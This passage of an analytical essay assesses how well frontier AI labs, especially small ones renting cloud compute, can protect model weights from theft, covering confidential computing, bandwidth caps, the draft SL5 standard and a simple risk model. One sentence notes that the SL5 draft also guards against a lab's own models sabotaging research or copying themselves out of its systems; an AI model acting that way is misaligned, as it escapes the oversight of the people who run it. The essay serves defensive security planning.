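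Attestation proves that a chip is running genuine firmware, but genuine firmware can have flaws, as the EDK II code did. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, found that the system is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Labs also have to trust NVIDIA to protect its signing keys, because anyone who stole them could make malicious firmware look genuine.

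Encryption and facility design don't restrain the lab's own researchers. Someone with permission to run code inside the sealed area can write code that copies the weights out, unless the lab has other controls.

### The cost in speed, for serving and for training

Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs to run the same jobs with and without confidential computing.

| Job | Slowdown |
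|---|---|
| Serving a model on one GPU, with improved software | Under 1% |
| Serving a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving a model on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit | 24% |

The calculations ran as fast as before, but encrypting the data that the chips sent to each other and to the processor caused delays. When a model is writing an answer, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory, which hides most of the delay. In training, the chips exchange large amounts of data at every step and have to wait for it.

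A slowdown of 10 to 13 percent would extend a 90-day run to between 99 and 102 days. A lab would need about 14,300 to 14,700 Blackwell chips instead of 13,000 to finish a 10^26 FLOP run on time. At the earlier upper estimate of $400 million for such a run, the protection would cost $40 million to $52 million, which is a lot of money but worth paying if it keeps the model from being stolen.

The 8-bit result looks worse for a lab that hopes to use fewer chips by training with shorter numbers. However, 8-bit training was slightly slower than 16-bit in this test even without confidential computing, so the test is probably not a good guide to how much confidential computing would slow a well-tuned 8-bit run.

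Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology is practical. Their comparisons are careful, though, and they reported the bad results along with the good ones. They measured only speed and assumed the technology was secure.

The bigger uncertainty is how well confidential computing works across the thousands of GPUs in a frontier run. NVIDIA's Blackwell design puts up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so 13,000 would form at least 1,625 groups that have to exchange gradients. A GPU normally sends data directly to the network card, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the processor's memory. Asad and Grunseid measured at most about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between a GPU and the processor, compared with about 52 without encryption. They didn't test traffic between servers, and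 there seems to be no public measurement for a whole training cluster.

The H100 is weaker in this respect because the traffic between GPUs of its generation isn't encrypted when eight of them work together in NVIDIA's protected mode. A lab that trains on older chips to save money therefore gets less protection from people who can reach the inside of the server.

Newer hardware should help. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Rubin generation protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single unit. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. By the earlier estimates, a 10^26 FLOP run would take 25 racks in 8-bit arithmetic or about 111 in 16-bit, so data would still have to travel between protected units. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports the company's figure of up to 800 gigabits per second for encrypting network traffic, ten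 times the speed of the detour on Blackwell. A new industry standard would make the detour unnecessary by letting GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, but the server that Asad and Grunseid tested didn't support it yet.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance with encryption on. That matches the best results for serving models, but a lab planning a training run should expect a larger slowdown.

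Confidential mode also makes hardware problems harder to diagnose. Engineers use detailed timing data to find slow or faulty chips, but NVIDIA turns off much of this data in confidential mode because it could reveal what the chip is working on. A developer mode turns it back on. The lab can also no longer let the provider's engineers inspect the weights to diagnose a faulty chip, and a thirty-person lab may have nobody free to do this itself.

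### What physical access still allows

NVIDIA promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as a device inserted between two chips to record their traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur explicitly exclude sophisticated physical attacks. They also exclude attempts to stop the machine from working, which an operator can always do by unplugging it.

The exclusion matters in practice. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud computing, points out that researchers showed in 2024 and 2025 how people with physical access to running machines could defeat some of these protections. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the weakness as a trade-off in which designers gave up some resistance to physical attack to make confidential computing fast. The cloud provider therefore has to guard the hardware.

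The design in *C8s* therefore requires customers to trust Amazon or Google not to tamper with the chips, but they don't have to trust the company's administrators or the software that manages the machines. This is an improvement because an administrator can copy data remotely, perhaps from many machines at once, while someone attacking the hardware has to stand at a rack, probably on camera, with equipment that doesn't belong there.

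The table applies this to the groups who work around a cluster. Its entries are judgments rather than test results, and they assume that the lab has set everything up correctly and holds its own keys.

| Group | Without confidential computing | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, cleaners and cooling staff | No easy route, unless they reach a server | Almost no route without expert help |
| Storage staff | Can copy checkpoints if the lab hasn't encrypted them | See encrypted files |
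| Network staff | Can read unencrypted traffic between machines | See encrypted traffic, if the protection covers every link |
| Cloud administrators | Can read memory remotely | Can stop the job, but shouldn't be able to read it |
| Rack technicians on a normal repair | Could attach a recording device | A simple device records only encrypted data |
| Specialists with long access to a running machine | Can probably get the weights | May still get them |
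| The chipmaker's firmware engineers | Could add a back door | Could still add a back door |

Ordinary encryption is enough to keep storage staff from the weights. Confidential computing makes the most difference in restricting cloud administrators, the group whose size a customer finds hardest to estimate.

People on an online forum disagreed about how much protection is already in place, and whether Anthropic's commitment to protect its weights covers cloud employees who can get at the hardware. One participant argued that well-built clouds already keep such employees away from customers' data. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, gives no employee, however senior, a way to log in and read that data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. On this view, critics were confusing being near a machine with having access to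 what is on it.

The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. Anthropic had published a white paper on what data centers would need to withstand such attacks (probably Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*), and the critic took it as a sign that today's data centers fall short. The critic guessed that even a mildly sophisticated team could read the weights if it had unlimited access to a typical rack running Anthropic's models.

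The two sides were partly talking about different thieves. Nitro protects well against a corrupt employee with a login, and probably against a bribed technician with ten minutes at a rack. The critic assumed a thief with unlimited time at the machine, which a technician doesn't have but a cloud company's leadership could arrange. Neither side cited a test on a rack that held a frontier model. The critic's general point about hardware matches NVIDIA's own exclusions, so current chips alone can't protect a lab from its cloud provider as a company, as opposed to the provider's individual employees.

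### Making the weights slow to copy

Even a thief who has decrypted the weights has to get them out of the building. A lab can slow this down by capping the bandwidth of its outgoing connection, preferably with a physical device that no software can override. The table shows how long it would take to send out a trillion-parameter model. The full copy, at two bytes per weight, is 2 terabytes. A thief who accepts somewhat lower quality could shrink it to half a terabyte by storing each weight in 4 bits.

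| Outgoing speed | Full copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. Someone who used only a tenth of a 1 megabit per second connection to avoid notice would need 463 days to take the 4-bit copy. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival could by then train an equally good model with about a tenth of the original compute, so the theft would hardly be worth the trouble.

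A link capped at one megabit per second can still carry roughly 20,000 words a second, at about six bytes per word, which is far more than thirty researchers can read. A site sending 50 words a second to each of a million people would need 2.4 gigabits per second, and a thief with that much bandwidth could take the full model in under two hours. A small lab without customers can therefore set a much lower cap than a large lab can at the sites that serve its users.

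AI systems that do research produce more text than people do, but most of it can stay inside the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, and sending out summaries instead of raw results.

A bandwidth cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. It also does little to protect algorithmic insights. In the FAR.AI talk *Security*, Thiergart pointed out that such a secret can be just a few lines of code. Ten kilobytes of code would get through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a tenth of a second. A rival can also distill the model from its answers, and a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out.

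The cap also has to cover every route by which data can leave. A hidden radio transmitter would bypass it, as would a network technician who could secretly replace the device that enforces it. The cap is therefore a useful backup to encryption and guards but can't adequately replace them.

### The draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues combine these measures in their draft for SL5, the security level meant to stop an operation with 1,000 people and a $1 billion budget. They wrote it mainly for a lab that is close to automating its AI research. Such a lab's best model may be worth more for internal research than for sale, so the lab can accept restrictions that would be unworkable for a public service. The draft also covers threats from the lab's own models, which might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of the lab's systems.

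The design has two layers. The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include offices as well as data centers. Two devices from different suppliers encrypt each link between sites, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The protected weights stay in Weight Enclaves inside this network, each within a single facility. Only code that the lab has tested and signed may run there. Researchers have to submit finished code and can't open a session and type commands, as they would on a normal cluster. Hardware caps how much can leave each enclave.

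These rules would greatly change researchers' daily work. A researcher who notices something strange in a training run normally opens the model and inspects it directly. In an enclave, the researcher would have to write a program to inspect it, get the program approved and wait for the result. A team of thirty may find this easier to organize than a team of three thousand because it submits less code, but it also has fewer people to review that code.

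The buildings have to block radio signals, because a capable spy can learn something from the faint signals that electronic equipment emits. Racks in the enclaves need additional shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

The hardest requirements concern the accelerators. The table compares them with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, based on the draft and on Nertney and Mandakolathur's description.

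| Requirement for the accelerator | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| A built-in identity and attestation | Yes |
| Only firmware that the manufacturer has signed | Yes |
| Encrypted links to other accelerators | Yes, for up to eight GPUs in a server |
| Memory that the accelerator itself closes to the host machine | Depends on the processor |
| Checks on all code that it runs, beyond firmware | Depends on the processor |
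| Protection of the working parts of the chip against tampering | Not against sophisticated attacks |

Relying on the processor gives an attacker another complicated chip to break. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even when the attacker fully controls the machine around it. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require the customer to trust the processor, as evidence that this is possible.

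A thief might also get around code signing by combining several approved operations into something harmful. To prevent this, the chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the lab could allow only a few large programs that it has checked from start to finish. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either method would work for training, where the code changes often.

The draft acknowledges other gaps. It gives no figure for the bandwidth cap because the right number depends on the attacker and the size of the model. It requires labs to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks, but nobody can reliably detect attacks by a sophisticated adversary. It's also unclear whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

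### RAND's secure data centers for finished models

In August 2026, RAND proposed secure inference data centers that would run finished models at SL5. RAND thinks they need only proven technology, so they seem to offer a way around the gaps in the SL5 draft. The design separates the facility into strictly isolated parts and connects some of them with data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most important components behave as intended.

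The design would be hard to use for training, though, because it depends on fixed software, little contact with the outside, and few people entering the facility. A training cluster can't easily meet any of these conditions.

A mathematical proof about a program applies only to one version of it, so researchers would need a new proof each time they changed a verified part of the training code. A lab could verify only a small core, such as the part that releases keys, but unverified code would still handle the weights.

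The size of a frontier training run is another obstacle. A few racks can run a copy of a large model, but a frontier training run needs thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, so engineers would also have to isolate and verify the network between them. The machines also need frequent repairs, so a facility that admits almost nobody would need many spares or would have to stop the run for maintenance.

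A lab could train on an ordinary cluster and then move the finished weights to a facility like RAND's. That would protect the weights for as long as the lab uses the model, and would help a small lab that wants to keep a dangerous model for internal use. But a thief could still take the weights from the cluster near the end of training, when they are almost as good as the final version.

### What labs can get now, and by 2029

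A lab can already encrypt its checkpoints, keep the keys, turn on confidential computing and cap its outgoing bandwidth. These measures should prevent most administrators and technicians from reading the weights on one server or Rubin rack during their normal work. The protection is less proven and probably slower across a whole training cluster. Criminals would struggle to steal the weights from such a setup, but a state that had recruited a specialist at the site might still succeed.

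By Nevo's crude calculation, a lab with ten trusted researchers and 25 outsiders who could read the weights had a 51 percent chance of a leak. If encryption cut the number of outsiders who could read them to five, the chance would fall to 26 percent. The figure of five is invented, but the example shows how much even imperfect encryption could reduce the risk.

Labs don't necessarily use these tools well. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or working toward SL3, and that some were well behind. That estimate is now more than a year old. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concludes that current best practices don't reach SL5.

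The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Encrypting traffic across whole clusters will probably be routine by then, since the parts are already becoming available. Chips that resist a state's physical attacks are much less certain. Designers have to build such features in before a chip goes into production, which takes years, so the accelerators of 2029 will have them only if chipmakers commit soon. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

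Experts seem to want hardware that protects model weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research which security work was most important. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth. Some of the study's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs, though the respondents chose the rankings. The module is still a proposal, so no lab can plan a training run around it.

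A small team can buy much of today's protection on similar terms to a large one. The security features come with the chips, and they slow computing by a percentage, so the added cost is lower for a lab with a smaller compute bill. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda. NVIDIA also offers AI labs a "bare-metal" version that keeps the provider outside the trusted area, but the lab has to operate and check the system itself. A thirty-person lab might need several security engineers for this, a much larger share of its staff than at a lab of three thousand.

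The protections SL5 requires are harder to buy in small amounts. A shielded building needs guards and vetted staff whether it holds 25 racks or 2,500, and a chipmaker is unlikely to redesign an accelerator for a customer that orders 1,800. A small lab will probably have to wait until larger customers or governments have paid for these protections, then rent space in someone else's facility.

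## How small labs obtain frontier compute, and what security comes with it

Most small labs with frontier ambitions rent their machines. Premise 4 of the objection is that a smaller research team doesn't reduce a lab's compute-side exposure. Three labs signed large compute deals in the summer of 2026, and we can check the premise against their contracts.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. By July 2026 the company had raised more than $7 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion, without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) that LinkedIn listed 33 people as working there. Some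 staff at a secretive lab may not list their jobs, but SSI is clearly a very small company.

On July 27, Nvidia announced that it would invest in SSI and give it access to Rubin chips. Neither company disclosed the amount, which press reports put at $5 billion. SSI said the money would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nothing suggests that SSI also plans to expand its staff tenfold. Daniel Levy, an SSI co-founder, wrote that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer".

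The companies haven't disclosed who will host and repair that computer, how many chips it will have or how much power it will draw, but a recent contract allows a rough estimate. According to *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026), Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $100,000 per GPU per year. If Rubin chips cost twice that, $5 billion would rent 25,000 of them for a year. They would fill about 350 racks and draw about 78 megawatts before cooling. A 10^26 FLOP run needs only about 8,000 of them. At the failure rates IBM reported, between four and ten of the machines would break every day, so SSI's 33 people would depend on a repair crew, probably another company's.

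SSI had relied mainly on Google's TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google designed those chips and ran the cloud that hosted them. Its parent company, Alphabet, which trains competing models, also owned part of SSI, as Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Moving to Nvidia's chips may bring in a new host, and if SSI keeps some TPUs, it will have to trust two sets of suppliers.

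The deal also exposed SSI's research in a way that encryption could not have prevented, because SSI chose to share it. NVIDIA (2026) says it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". A few dozen people had kept that research secret for two years, and then an unknown number of people at NVIDIA learned at least part of it. SSI presumably decided that the investment and the chips were worth the disclosure. A lab that can pay for its chips out of revenue has less need to explain its research to the seller.

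Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Nvidia's chief executive lost the job in November 2026 over a relationship with a woman whom US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. Nvidia's board doesn't think company secrets were compromised, China denies any espionage, and nothing public connects the case to SSI. But SSI can't vet Nvidia's staff or investigate a leak there.

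### Reflection and Recursive

Reflection AI, the startup behind the Beam model, rents Nvidia GB300 chips at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis. It pays $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), for a total of about $6.3 billion. At the price Google pays SpaceX, the monthly payment would cover about 18,000 chips, though the chip types may differ. Based on the earlier figures, that many chips would need about 250 racks and 49 megawatts, including cooling, and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 64 days.

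FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Reflection had about 230 employees in July, up from roughly 60 the previous fall, but doesn't give a source for the figure. So Reflection is small only compared with the leading labs. It also has a $1 billion deal with a second provider, Nebius.

SpaceX trains its own Grok models and also rents machines to Anthropic, so Reflection shares a site with two competitors. Reflection's 18,000 chips would make up about 3 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2. Reflection published the weights of Beam 1.0 in October, so a thief has little reason to steal them. But someone at the site could still steal an unreleased model or the training methods, or tamper with a model before thousands of people download it.

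Recursive, which builds AI systems to automate AI research, has about 25 employees and a $410 million, multi-year contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Recursive committed roughly two-thirds of the money it had raised to the contract, according to The Next Web's *Recursive is spending two-thirds of its funding on one AWS bill*. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said the company cared less about headcount than about "agent count".

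Recursive seems to be buying much less compute than a frontier lab, although The Next Web describes it as buying like one. At the earlier upper estimate of $5.70 per H100-hour, the whole contract would pay for a single 10^26 FLOP run. Spread over three years, it would pay for about 2,700 H100s running continuously. Reflection spends the same amount with SpaceX in less than three months, and Anthropic spent that much on compute about every four days in the third quarter of 2026. Recursive's exposure is real, but it is therefore weak evidence about the exposure of a lab that trains at the frontier.

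Nvidia owns part of all three labs. It also invested in Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that plans to deploy at least a gigawatt of Rubin systems, according to NVIDIA. These labs therefore depend on one company for money as well as hardware, and a spy there might learn about several of them at once. In October, Constantin (2026) reported that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection or increase its $800m stake in it.

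### A small lab with its own cluster

No lab with a few dozen people seems to be publicly known to own a frontier-sized cluster. The closest well-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with roughly 200 employees at the end of 2024. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and the company's own engineers wrote much of the software for storage, scheduling and communication between chips.

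That cluster was large when High-Flyer built it, but at 40 percent utilization it would take about two and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so it has less to protect than a lab like SSI.

A lab that owns its cluster still needs people to service it. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of 32,500 H100s needs 20 to 30 people with hands-on access. A lab of 33 that bought such a cluster and hired its own technicians would grow to between 53 and 63 people, losing some of the apparent security advantage of a small team. But it could choose, vet and fire those technicians itself, which would improve its security if someone at the lab knew how to do this well.

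### Renting, leasing and owning

A lab can rent compute from a large cloud such as AWS, or from a specialist provider such as Nebius or CoreWeave, which mainly rents out accelerators. It can also lease a building and fill it with its own machines, or own both the building and the machines. The table compares typical arrangements. Its entries are judgments, and a contract can change most of them.

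| Arrangement | Who holds the encryption keys | Who repairs the servers | Who else shares the site | What the lab can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The lab if it insists, otherwise the cloud's key service | The cloud's staff | Many other customers | Auditors' reports, and attestation from the chips |
| Specialist provider | The lab or the provider | The provider's staff or its contractors | Often a few large customers, including rivals | The same, and perhaps the racks |
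| Leased building | The lab | The lab's staff or contractors | Nobody else, though the landlord's staff run the power and cooling | Its own machines and most of the building |
| Owned building | The lab | The lab's staff and the makers' engineers | Nobody | Everything except the insides of chips and secret firmware |

A lab should keep its own encryption keys under any of these arrangements. This costs little, but the lab has to be careful, because if it loses the only key to a checkpoint, it can no longer decrypt that checkpoint.

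Security varies most among specialist providers. Some rent space in another company's building, where that company's guards and engineers may be able to reach the racks. But a specialist may also give a lab that fills half a building more attention than a large cloud would, including a locked area for its racks and a short list of technicians who may enter. SpaceX doesn't fit neatly into the table because it is a rival lab with spare machines.

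A leased building suits a lab with a steady need for tens of megawatts. Reflection's estimated 49-megawatt share of Colossus 2 would be large enough to fill one, but Recursive's contract is too small. Leasing a building removes other customers and a cloud's administrators from the attack surface, but the lab then needs its own administrators to run the cluster.

### What the cloud secures and what the customer secures

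Cloud contracts split security duties between the provider and the customer. Amazon calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. In a typical training run on rented virtual machines, the provider guards the building, vets technicians, destroys old drives, and updates the firmware and the hypervisor. The lab decides who can read the checkpoints, updates the operating system, checks the packages it installs, and watches for suspicious logins.

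How the provider and the lab divide responsibility for security depends on the service. If the lab rents a managed service, the provider also maintains the operating system and the scheduler, which saves the lab work but gives more of the provider's software access to the model. If the lab rents bare-metal machines, it controls and must secure nearly everything above the firmware.

Even a secure cloud provider can't make up for a customer's mistakes. In 2019, a hacker stole data on about 100 million people in the United States from Capital One, a bank that stored the data on AWS. The hacker got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured. She had once worked for Amazon, but the break-in didn't require an employee's access. If a small lab made a similar mistake, it would be lab-side exposure, even though the files are in someone else's data center.

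A customer can also lose data through its provider's mistakes, even if it makes none itself. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft. The State Department noticed the intrusion and reported it to Microsoft, partly because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers had. A lab can't prevent its provider's failures, but it may notice one if it has good logs and someone to read them.

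### The protection that a tenant inherits

The best reply to the objection is that a lab that rents compute gets its provider's defenses as well as its weaknesses. After the 2023 break-in, Microsoft said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, or about a thousand for every person at SSI. Even if Microsoft counted generously, no small lab could build a security team of similar size.

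Much of this work protects small customers as well as large ones, because both use the same firmware, hypervisor and buildings. The former engineer who called infrastructure security "pretty sketchy" outside the largest companies also advised small ones to use Google's cloud, office software and laptops, guessing that this could give them 80 to 90 percent of the practical protections that Google's own staff have. The guess was tentative and dates from 2022, but it makes sense for attacks by criminals, who mostly rely on stolen passwords and unpatched software.

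Renting from a good cloud provider probably protects a small lab from criminals better than running its own data center would. A lab of thirty-three people with its own data center would have fewer outsiders around its systems, but it would install fixes more slowly and have nobody watching for intruders overnight.

Against a leading state, it is less clear whether a lab is safer in a large cloud or in its own building. A large cloud has more valuable customers, so a state can justify spending more to break into it, and the 2023 attack on Microsoft succeeded against one of the biggest security teams in the world. Microsoft's digital escorts also couldn't always understand the engineers they supervised. A lab with its own building could avoid being caught up in an attack on a cloud's other customers, but it would have to withstand a direct attack with a far smaller security team.

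The protection small labs inherit from cloud providers mainly reduces the handicap of having few defenders. It isn't evidence that small labs are safer than large ones, since large labs rent from the same clouds.

### What a small tenant lacks

A provider has less reason to accommodate a customer it can easily replace. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*, so SpaceX would have a strong reason to agree if Anthropic demanded a separate entrance or new locks on the racks. Reflection has less influence because it pays $150 million a month, about 6 percent of what SpaceX charges Anthropic, Google and Reflection combined. Recursive has even less influence over AWS, whose largest AI customers reserve whole gigawatts.

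A lab with a famous founder may get a say in hardware plans that its spending wouldn't justify. SSI and Nvidia plan to work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, and Recursive and AWS plan to develop infrastructure for automated research together, according to Amazon (2026). Neither announcement mentions security features, though, and SSI had to show Nvidia its research.

Few small labs have their own inspectors. A large lab can send staff to check who has access to the racks, whether the seals on new servers are intact and what happens to failed drives. A lab of 30 people will mostly rely on a report by the provider's auditors, who usually test against standards not written for AI training. It could hire consultants to inspect the site occasionally if its contract allows visits, which are easier to negotiate before signing, while the provider still wants the business.

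Counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies, may be the largest gap. Ma cites figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence in 2026, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026 and Nvidia 16. LinkedIn listed 33 people in total at SSI, the same number Anthropic hired for counterintelligence in 2026.

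The comparison is a little unfair, because a lab with fewer employees has fewer people to investigate. A lab of thirty would need only a third of a specialist to match the ratio at a lab of three thousand with 33. But a small lab still has to worry about technicians, suppliers and investors, and that work doesn't shrink with its headcount. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds the supply. Money isn't the main obstacle, since most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year and SSI has raised billions.

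Specialists don't catch everything, either. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. A team of thirty might notice a colleague's odd behavior sooner, because everyone knows everyone. But its leaders probably know nearly all its secrets, which makes them obvious targets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, advises companies to give staff a way to intervene when the boss ignores a warning, which is hard to arrange when the whole staff works for two founders.

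### Team size, providers or spending

Large labs rent compute too, often from several companies at once. Google has its own data centers and chips but still rents from SpaceX. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) describes the deal as SpaceX's second with an AI competitor within weeks.

| Lab | Staff | Reported money for compute | Reported providers |
|---|---|---|---|
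| Recursive | About 25 | $410 million over several years | AWS |
| SSI | About 33 | Unknown, but Nvidia reportedly invested $5 billion | Google, then an undisclosed host for Nvidia's chips |
| Reflection | About 230 | $1.8 billion a year to SpaceX, and $1 billion to Nebius | SpaceX and Nebius |
| Anthropic | Thousands | Nearly $10 billion in one quarter | Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others |

Staff, spending and providers mostly rise together in this table, so we can't tell from these four labs which of the three drives exposure. But we can consider what adding each would change. Hiring another researcher adds nobody to the compute side unless their experiments need more chips. Adding ten thousand chips at the same site means more repairs and probably a few more technicians. Adding a second provider brings a new set of administrators, management software and building staff, and often another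 copy of the weights.

Suppose each provider's central systems and administrators create a 4 percent chance of a leak, and the people who service the chips add 1 percent for every 10,000 chips. A lab with 10,000 chips at one provider then has about a 5 percent chance of a leak through its compute provider. Quadrupling the chips at that provider raises the chance to 8 percent, while spreading the 40,000 chips evenly over four providers raises it to 18 percent. These figures are invented and assume that administrators pose a greater risk than technicians. That is probably right for a lab that relies on ordinary encryption, but confidential computing would narrow the difference.

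So compute-side exposure probably depends most on the number of providers, then on spending, with team size having little direct effect. Premise 4 is right that a small team doesn't by itself reduce this exposure. But a small team often has few customers and one provider, so a lab like SSI may well have less compute-side exposure than Anthropic even if both train equally large models. The choice of provider also matters, since one careless provider could create more exposure than three careful ones.

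A lab that relies on a single provider also risks losing its compute at short notice. Either side can end Reflection's contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, which is about as long as a frontier training run takes. Google's and Anthropic's contracts have similar terms, as 杨 reports in *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*. But Anthropic could move some of its work to Amazon or Google, while a lab with one provider might have to stop training. Reflection's deal with Nebius gives it a second provider, but it also means trusting a second company's administrators.

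## How much of the small team's advantage is left

The four premises can be combined in a simple model with two numbers. Let f be the chance that someone steals a model's weights through the compute side while they are worth stealing, and let t be the same chance for the lab side. If the two are independent, the weights stay safe with a chance of (1 − f)(1 − t), so

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − t)

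A small team lowers t. According to premise 4 of the objection, it does nothing to f.

In the table, t is 2 percent for a small team and 15 percent for a large one. These values and the values of f are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

| f, the same for both labs | Small team's total | Large team's total | Small team's risk as a share of the large team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 15.0% | 13% |
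| 1% | 3.0% | 15.9% | 19% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 23.5% | 50% |
| 40% | 41.2% | 49.0% | 84% |

The small lab carries more than half of the large lab's risk when

2 × [1 − (1 − f)(1 − t_small)] > 1 − (1 − f)(1 − t_large)

Collecting the terms that contain (1 − f) gives 1 > (1 − f)(1 + t_large − 2 × t_small). Dividing by (1 − f) and subtracting 1 from both sides leaves

f/(1 − f) > t_large − 2 × t_small

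Here the right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, so the small lab passes the halfway mark when f is above about 9.9 percent.

That threshold depends on how carefully the large lab controls its own staff's access. If it cuts its lab-side chance from 15 to 6 percent by giving fewer people access, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. If it is careless and its lab-side chance is 50 percent, f has to exceed about 32 percent before the small lab carries more than half the large lab's risk.

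Ratios also make the small team's advantage look more fragile than it is. The gap between the two totals is 13 percentage points multiplied by (1 − f). Even with a very insecure data center, where f is 40 percent, the gap is still 7.8 points, or 60 percent of what it would be if f were zero. If a stolen model does the same harm whoever trained it, the gap in points matters more than the ratio, because it gives the number of thefts avoided.

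A single small lab's advantage doesn't carry over to an industry of small labs, though. With f at 10 percent, the chance that at least one of three independent small labs loses its weights is 31 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for one large lab.

### Attacks that use both sides

The formula treats the two sides as separate ways in, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real campaigns usually combine several techniques, in sequence or in parallel. An attacker might trick a researcher out of a password and then need a flaw in the cluster's defenses to get the weights out. Both steps have to work, so their chances multiply. If the compute step works 10 percent of the time, and the password step works 2 percent of the time at the small lab and 15 percent at the large one, the attack succeeds 0.2 percent of the time at the small lab and 1.5 percent at the large one. The small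 lab keeps its whole 7.5-fold advantage, however weak the cluster's defenses are.

Collusion is similar. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which covers models that labs use only internally, considers outside attackers only when they work with an insider. A technician who can copy an encrypted checkpoint might look for a researcher willing to sell the key, and a small team has fewer researchers to approach.

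The two chances may also be linked because the same managers neglect both sides, or because a determined attacker targets both. Whatever the link, the total risk is at least the larger of f and t and at most their sum. With f at 10 percent, the small lab's risk is between 10 and 12 percent and the large lab's is between 15 and 25 percent. The small lab's risk is 67 percent of the large lab's if the paths overlap as much as possible and 48 percent if they never overlap, so at this value of f the small lab keeps some of its advantage even if the two chances aren't independent.

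The assumption that f is the same for both labs matters more. A small lab that rents compute has little bargaining power and few inspectors, which raises its f, but it often has one provider and few customers, which lowers it. If the large lab's f is 10 percent, the small lab would lose its advantage only if its own f reached 22 percent, which could happen with a careless provider.

A good provider could do the opposite. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a leak from using 40,000 chips was 8 percent with one provider and 18 percent with the chips spread over four. If the small lab uses one provider and the large lab uses four, their total chances of a leak are about 10 and 30 percent, respectively.

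### If the attacker takes only the easiest path

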